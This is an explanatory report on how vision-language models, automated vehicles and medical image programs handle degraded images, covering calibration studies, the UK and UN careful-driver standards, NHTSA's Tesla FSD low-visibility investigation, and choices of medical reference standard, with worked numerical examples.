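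Ferdous also tried to correct the model's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a number chosen on a separate set of photographs. The photographs in this set were clean, and the model was slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the correction raised its confidence. This nearly eliminated the calibration error on clean photographs but increased it from 0.65 to 0.76 on the darkest ones.

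The models had no option to abstain, and Ferdous tested no people, so it is unclear whether the best response to the darkest photographs was the name of the dish or "cannot tell". The models were overconfident in either case, but they may have failed to recognise food that people could still see.

Ferdous also summarises a 2025 study in which Borszukovszki and colleagues tested three larger, now outdated models: GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. These models were overconfident too, and their calibration worsened as the images became more degraded. Higher refusal rates went with better calibration.

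### When damage seems to help

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on Bench-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions about images with 19 kinds of damage at five levels. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' probabilities less reliable.

Accuracy can rise on blurred images by luck. Suppose a model is wrong on 60 of 100 four-option questions, and slight blur makes it switch to another option at random on 15 of those 60. About five of the new answers will be right. If the blur also makes three previously right answers wrong, accuracy rises by about two points, even though the model has gained no information from the images.

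To build Bench-C, Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and favoured those on which three small models changed their answers as the damage increased. The results therefore show how models fail on questions that are sensitive to image damage, but not how often they fail in general. Sui and colleagues also compared each model's answers with its own answers to clean images and included no human baseline, so the results don't show which questions people could still have answered.

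To measure how well confidence matches correctness, Sui and colleagues use the gap

| 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 | − | confidence in the answer |

where the result counts as positive whichever number is larger. This gap isn't a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% gives an average gap of 0.48, while reporting 100% gives only 0.40. Squaring the gap would fix the problem, because the honest report would then average 0.24 and the exaggerated one 0.40. Sui and colleagues use the measure to compare a model before and after damage, and they combine it with a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. But a smaller gap on damaged images can still mean that the model has become more overconfident.

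Models can also answer without relying on the image. According to *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, the benchmark DriveBench tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions with clean images, damaged images and no images. The models often answered from general knowledge or clues in the question, especially when the image was damaged or missing. If most cars in a test are driving straight ahead, a model that always answers "straight ahead" will usually be right, so accuracy alone won't show whether it used the image.

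## Standards used for driving and medical images

Vehicle regulators compare an automated car with a careful human driver. Medical researchers can often check an image-reading program's answers against a biopsy or a better scan, which may reveal a disease that no doctor saw in the original image.

### The careful driver in British law

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally. To help judge this, the transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, explains that the Act aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make the roads safer overall.

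The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" such a driver. This is stricter than requiring a vehicle to match the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. When an earlier government proposed a similar standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Critics have called the draft's standard unambitious, given what the vehicles can do. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes.

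The legal standard treats the human driver's performance as a minimum. A car may detect a pedestrian whom no driver could see, and the department mentions earlier detection of hazards as a possible benefit. In VisAlign, by contrast, a model that confidently names an animal people can't see departs from the human label. The legal standard also differs from Hu and colleagues' requirement, which uses human tolerance to decide which damaged images a vision system must handle.

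The legal comparison also concerns driving, not image classification. Respondents to a government call for evidence listed adapting to driving conditions among the habits of a careful driver. A careful driver who sees only grey fog slows down without knowing whether a lorry is ahead. A self-driving car can do the same, so it can meet the standard without identifying what the fog hides.

Evidence about driving therefore comes from many journeys. The department cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reporting 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. It cautions that the findings come from one operator and may not apply to others. The findings also don't show how well the cars recognise objects in fog, since a car can avoid crashes by slowing down.

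### International rules and impaired sensors

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane. It sets exact figures for some situations, such as a minimum distance of 26.7 metres from the vehicle in front at 60 km/h. In conditions that its specific collision rules don't cover, the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" could be, according to the text published by Lexploria, a legal research service.

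According to a copy of an amended version from MarkLines, an automotive information service, an active system must manage all situations, including failures, without endangering anyone. It must also be able to hand control back safely and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. This general duty covers a camera that fails in fog, so the system can't stop working and leave an unprepared driver to handle the danger.

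The UN rules for driver-assistance systems, in the version on EUR-Lex (the European Union's legal database), allow for the possibility that a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions. The driver is expected to be in control at all times, which makes sense only if the driver is watching the road and can tell when to intervene.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving, still a draft when the British department quoted it in June 2026, also requires safety at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposal to call this driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and to let manufacturers explain how they apply the idea, with no single method presumed better. A simulated driver who anticipates danger avoids more collisions than one who only reacts, so a manufacturer that models a purely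 reactive driver gives its cars an easier standard to meet.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software detects when conditions have degraded its cameras' view. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It then added software to detect this kind of degradation.

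NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first phase of the investigation, from October 2024 to March 2026, and reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

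The software therefore allegedly failed both to perceive its surroundings and to detect that its view was degraded. The alleged defect is the second failure, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

A calculation shows why noticing matters so much. If a car travels at speed v, starts braking after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a, it needs this distance to stop:

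d = v × t + v² / (2a)

If a car starts braking after a delay of 1.5 seconds and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it can stop within 50 metres from about 65 km/h and within 100 metres from about 102 km/h. Suppose the software sets the speed for 100 metres of visibility but detects a stationary lorry only at 50. At 102 km/h, the car covers more than 42 metres before the brakes come on and hits the lorry at about 95 km/h. If the software had correctly estimated its detection range at 50 metres, it would have slowed the car to about 65 km/h, and the car would have stopped in time.

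NHTSA's letter asks for the kind of evidence that would show whether FSD recognises its limits:

- the distances at which it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- the time between an obstruction coming into view, the software recognising the problem, and the driver getting an alert;
- the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses by the software that detects poor visibility;
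- any trade-offs from changes that Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking.

For conditions that vary in severity, the agency wants physical measurements such as the visibility range, which would be easier to compare with real road conditions than ImageNet-C's severity levels. In its letter, the agency also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Drivers may miss an alert even when the system has correctly detected that its view is degraded.

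Tesla started work on an update to its detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has publicly claimed that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the glare problem. NHTSA didn't know at the end of the first phase of its investigation when Tesla had released that technique or which cars had it.

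In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which focuses on whether FSD can detect degraded conditions and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, reports that the analysis covers roughly 3.2 million vehicles and is the last step before the agency either closes the case or pushes for a recall. Electrek also highlights NHTSA's request for material about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document's title is not evidence that radar would have prevented the nine crashes.

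Tesla originally had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one for crash data. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, still listed the engineering analysis as the latest step, so the alleged defect had not been proven by then.

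### The reference standard in medicine

In medicine, the reference standard is the method researchers accept for determining whether a patient has a disease. They use it to calculate a test's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share without it who test negative.

The reference standard for a program that reads chest X-rays can be radiologists' readings of the same images. Several radiologists read each X-ray, and the researchers use the majority opinion or ask the radiologists to discuss the case until they agree. This is a form of the human standard, with experts as the viewers.

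The reference standard for a chest X-ray can also come from outside the image, through a CT scan, a biopsy or follow-up. A CT scan shows the chest in cross-section and can reveal a small lump, or nodule, that a rib hides on the X-ray. In a biopsy, a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it. Follow-up means waiting to see whether the disease appears. These methods resemble the original-class standard because they are used to establish whether the patient has the disease, not what a viewer can see in the X-ray. They still involve human judgement, since a pathologist has to interpret the tissue.

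Suppose 1,000 patients have an X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. The table shows how many belong to each group and how many a program flags from the X-ray alone.

| Radiologists' reading of the X-ray | CT shows a nodule | CT shows no nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 60 patients, 57 flagged | 20 patients, 8 flagged |
| No nodule | 40 patients, 25 flagged | 880 patients, 20 flagged |

If the radiologists' reading counts as correct, the program finds 65 of 80 nodules, a sensitivity of 81%, and raises 45 false alarms. If the CT scan counts as correct, it finds 82 of 100, or 82%, and raises 28 false alarms. Its sensitivity hardly changes, but the CT scan shows that 25 of the 45 false alarms were real nodules that the radiologists missed.

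The choice of standard matters more when comparing the program with people. The radiologists find only 60% of the nodules shown by the CT scan, so the program is clearly more sensitive by that standard. If the radiologists' own reading is the standard, they are always right and no program can do better. A second program that copied the radiologists would rank below the first by the CT scan, with a sensitivity of 60%, but above it by the radiologists' reading, with a sensitivity of 100%.

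As a standard, the CT scan shares a drawback with the original class, because a nodule that it reveals may have left no trace on the X-ray. But if a program reliably finds nodules that radiologists miss, and shortcuts can't explain its success, the X-rays must contain signs of those nodules, just as they contain signs of patients' recorded race.

### When the better evidence is incomplete

A biopsy is invasive, so doctors rarely perform one on a patient who seems healthy. This can make a test look much better at finding disease than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a program flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy patients. Its true sensitivity and specificity are 80% and 90%.

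Now suppose doctors take biopsies from everyone the program flagged but from only a tenth of the others, chosen at random. They find all 80 flagged cancers but only two of the 20 that the program missed. If the researchers count only patients with a biopsy, the sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%. They also have results for 90 healthy patients whom the program flagged and 81 whom it cleared, so the specificity appears to be 81/171, or 47%. Both figures can be badly wrong even if every biopsy result is accurate. The researchers can correct them by counting each unflagged patient who had a biopsy ten times, because they know that one in ten unflagged patients was tested.

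Checking a program's answers through patient follow-up avoids unnecessary biopsies, but the program's measured accuracy depends on how long the researchers wait. Suppose a program flags the breast scans of 100 patients. Within one year, doctors find cancer in 60 of those patients and in ten patients the program had cleared. By the end of three years, they have found it in 75 of the flagged patients and 40 of the cleared ones.

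| Length of follow-up | Flagged patients with cancer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Three years | 75 of 100 (75%) | 75 of 115 (65%) |

The program's answers are the same in both rows. With longer follow-up, 15 of its apparent false alarms turn out to be cancers, but it also has 30 more missed cancers, some of which may not have existed on the day of the scan. The original class is therefore less certain when it comes from follow-up than when it comes from a photograph of an elephant, because the patient can change after the scan.

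### The costs of answering and abstaining

An elephant benchmark can treat "cannot tell" as free. In a car or a hospital, abstaining has a cost. The earlier condition for answering was p > L / (1 + L), where p is the chance of being right and L the penalty for a wrong answer. If abstaining loses b points, the condition becomes

p > (L − b) / (1 + L)

With L = 99 and no penalty for abstaining, an answer has to be more than 99% likely to be right. A 9-point penalty for abstaining lowers the threshold to 90%.

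A doctor who can't interpret an X-ray can often order a CT scan. The patient has to wait and receives more radiation, but the delay is usually acceptable. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second, and its driver may need several seconds to understand a warning and take over, so an abstention one second before a crash is almost useless. The car also can't brake hard or hand control to the driver at every patch of mist, because sudden braking can cause a crash behind it and frequent false alarms lead drivers to ignore the alert.

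Driving and medicine also differ in whether an answer can be checked before someone acts on it. A surgeon can usually wait for a biopsy before removing a suspected tumour. A driver often has no time to confirm that something is in the fog before the car needs to brake. Sensor recordings may later show whether the car was right, and developers can use them to measure how often the system is wrong, but they come too late to help the driver.

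### Where a human ceiling helps

Treating human perception as the upper limit would discard the 25 nodules that the program found and the radiologists missed, even though a CT scan can check each one. Similarly, if a car's radar detected a stationary lorry in fog but the system ignored it until the driver could see it too, it might be too late to stop.

The limit is more useful when an irreversible decision would rest on the program's answer alone. If a program reports a tumour that no radiologist can see and no other test can confirm, the surgeon can't tell whether the program is right. A hospital can reasonably refuse to operate on that evidence, but it can still record the finding and compare it with what happens to the patient. Over many patients, these comparisons would show how far to trust such reports.

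A car should treat the answers "there is an obstacle" and "the road is clear" differently, even if both come from the same foggy image. A driver who sees only fog can't check either answer in time. Slowing down for a reported obstacle is what a careful driver in fog would do anyway, but keeping up speed because the road is reported clear could kill someone if the system has missed a single lorry. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, its developers would need about 3,000 independent tests with an obstacle in comparable fog and no misses. Until they have that evidence, the car should go no faster than a careful driver could safely go with the same view.
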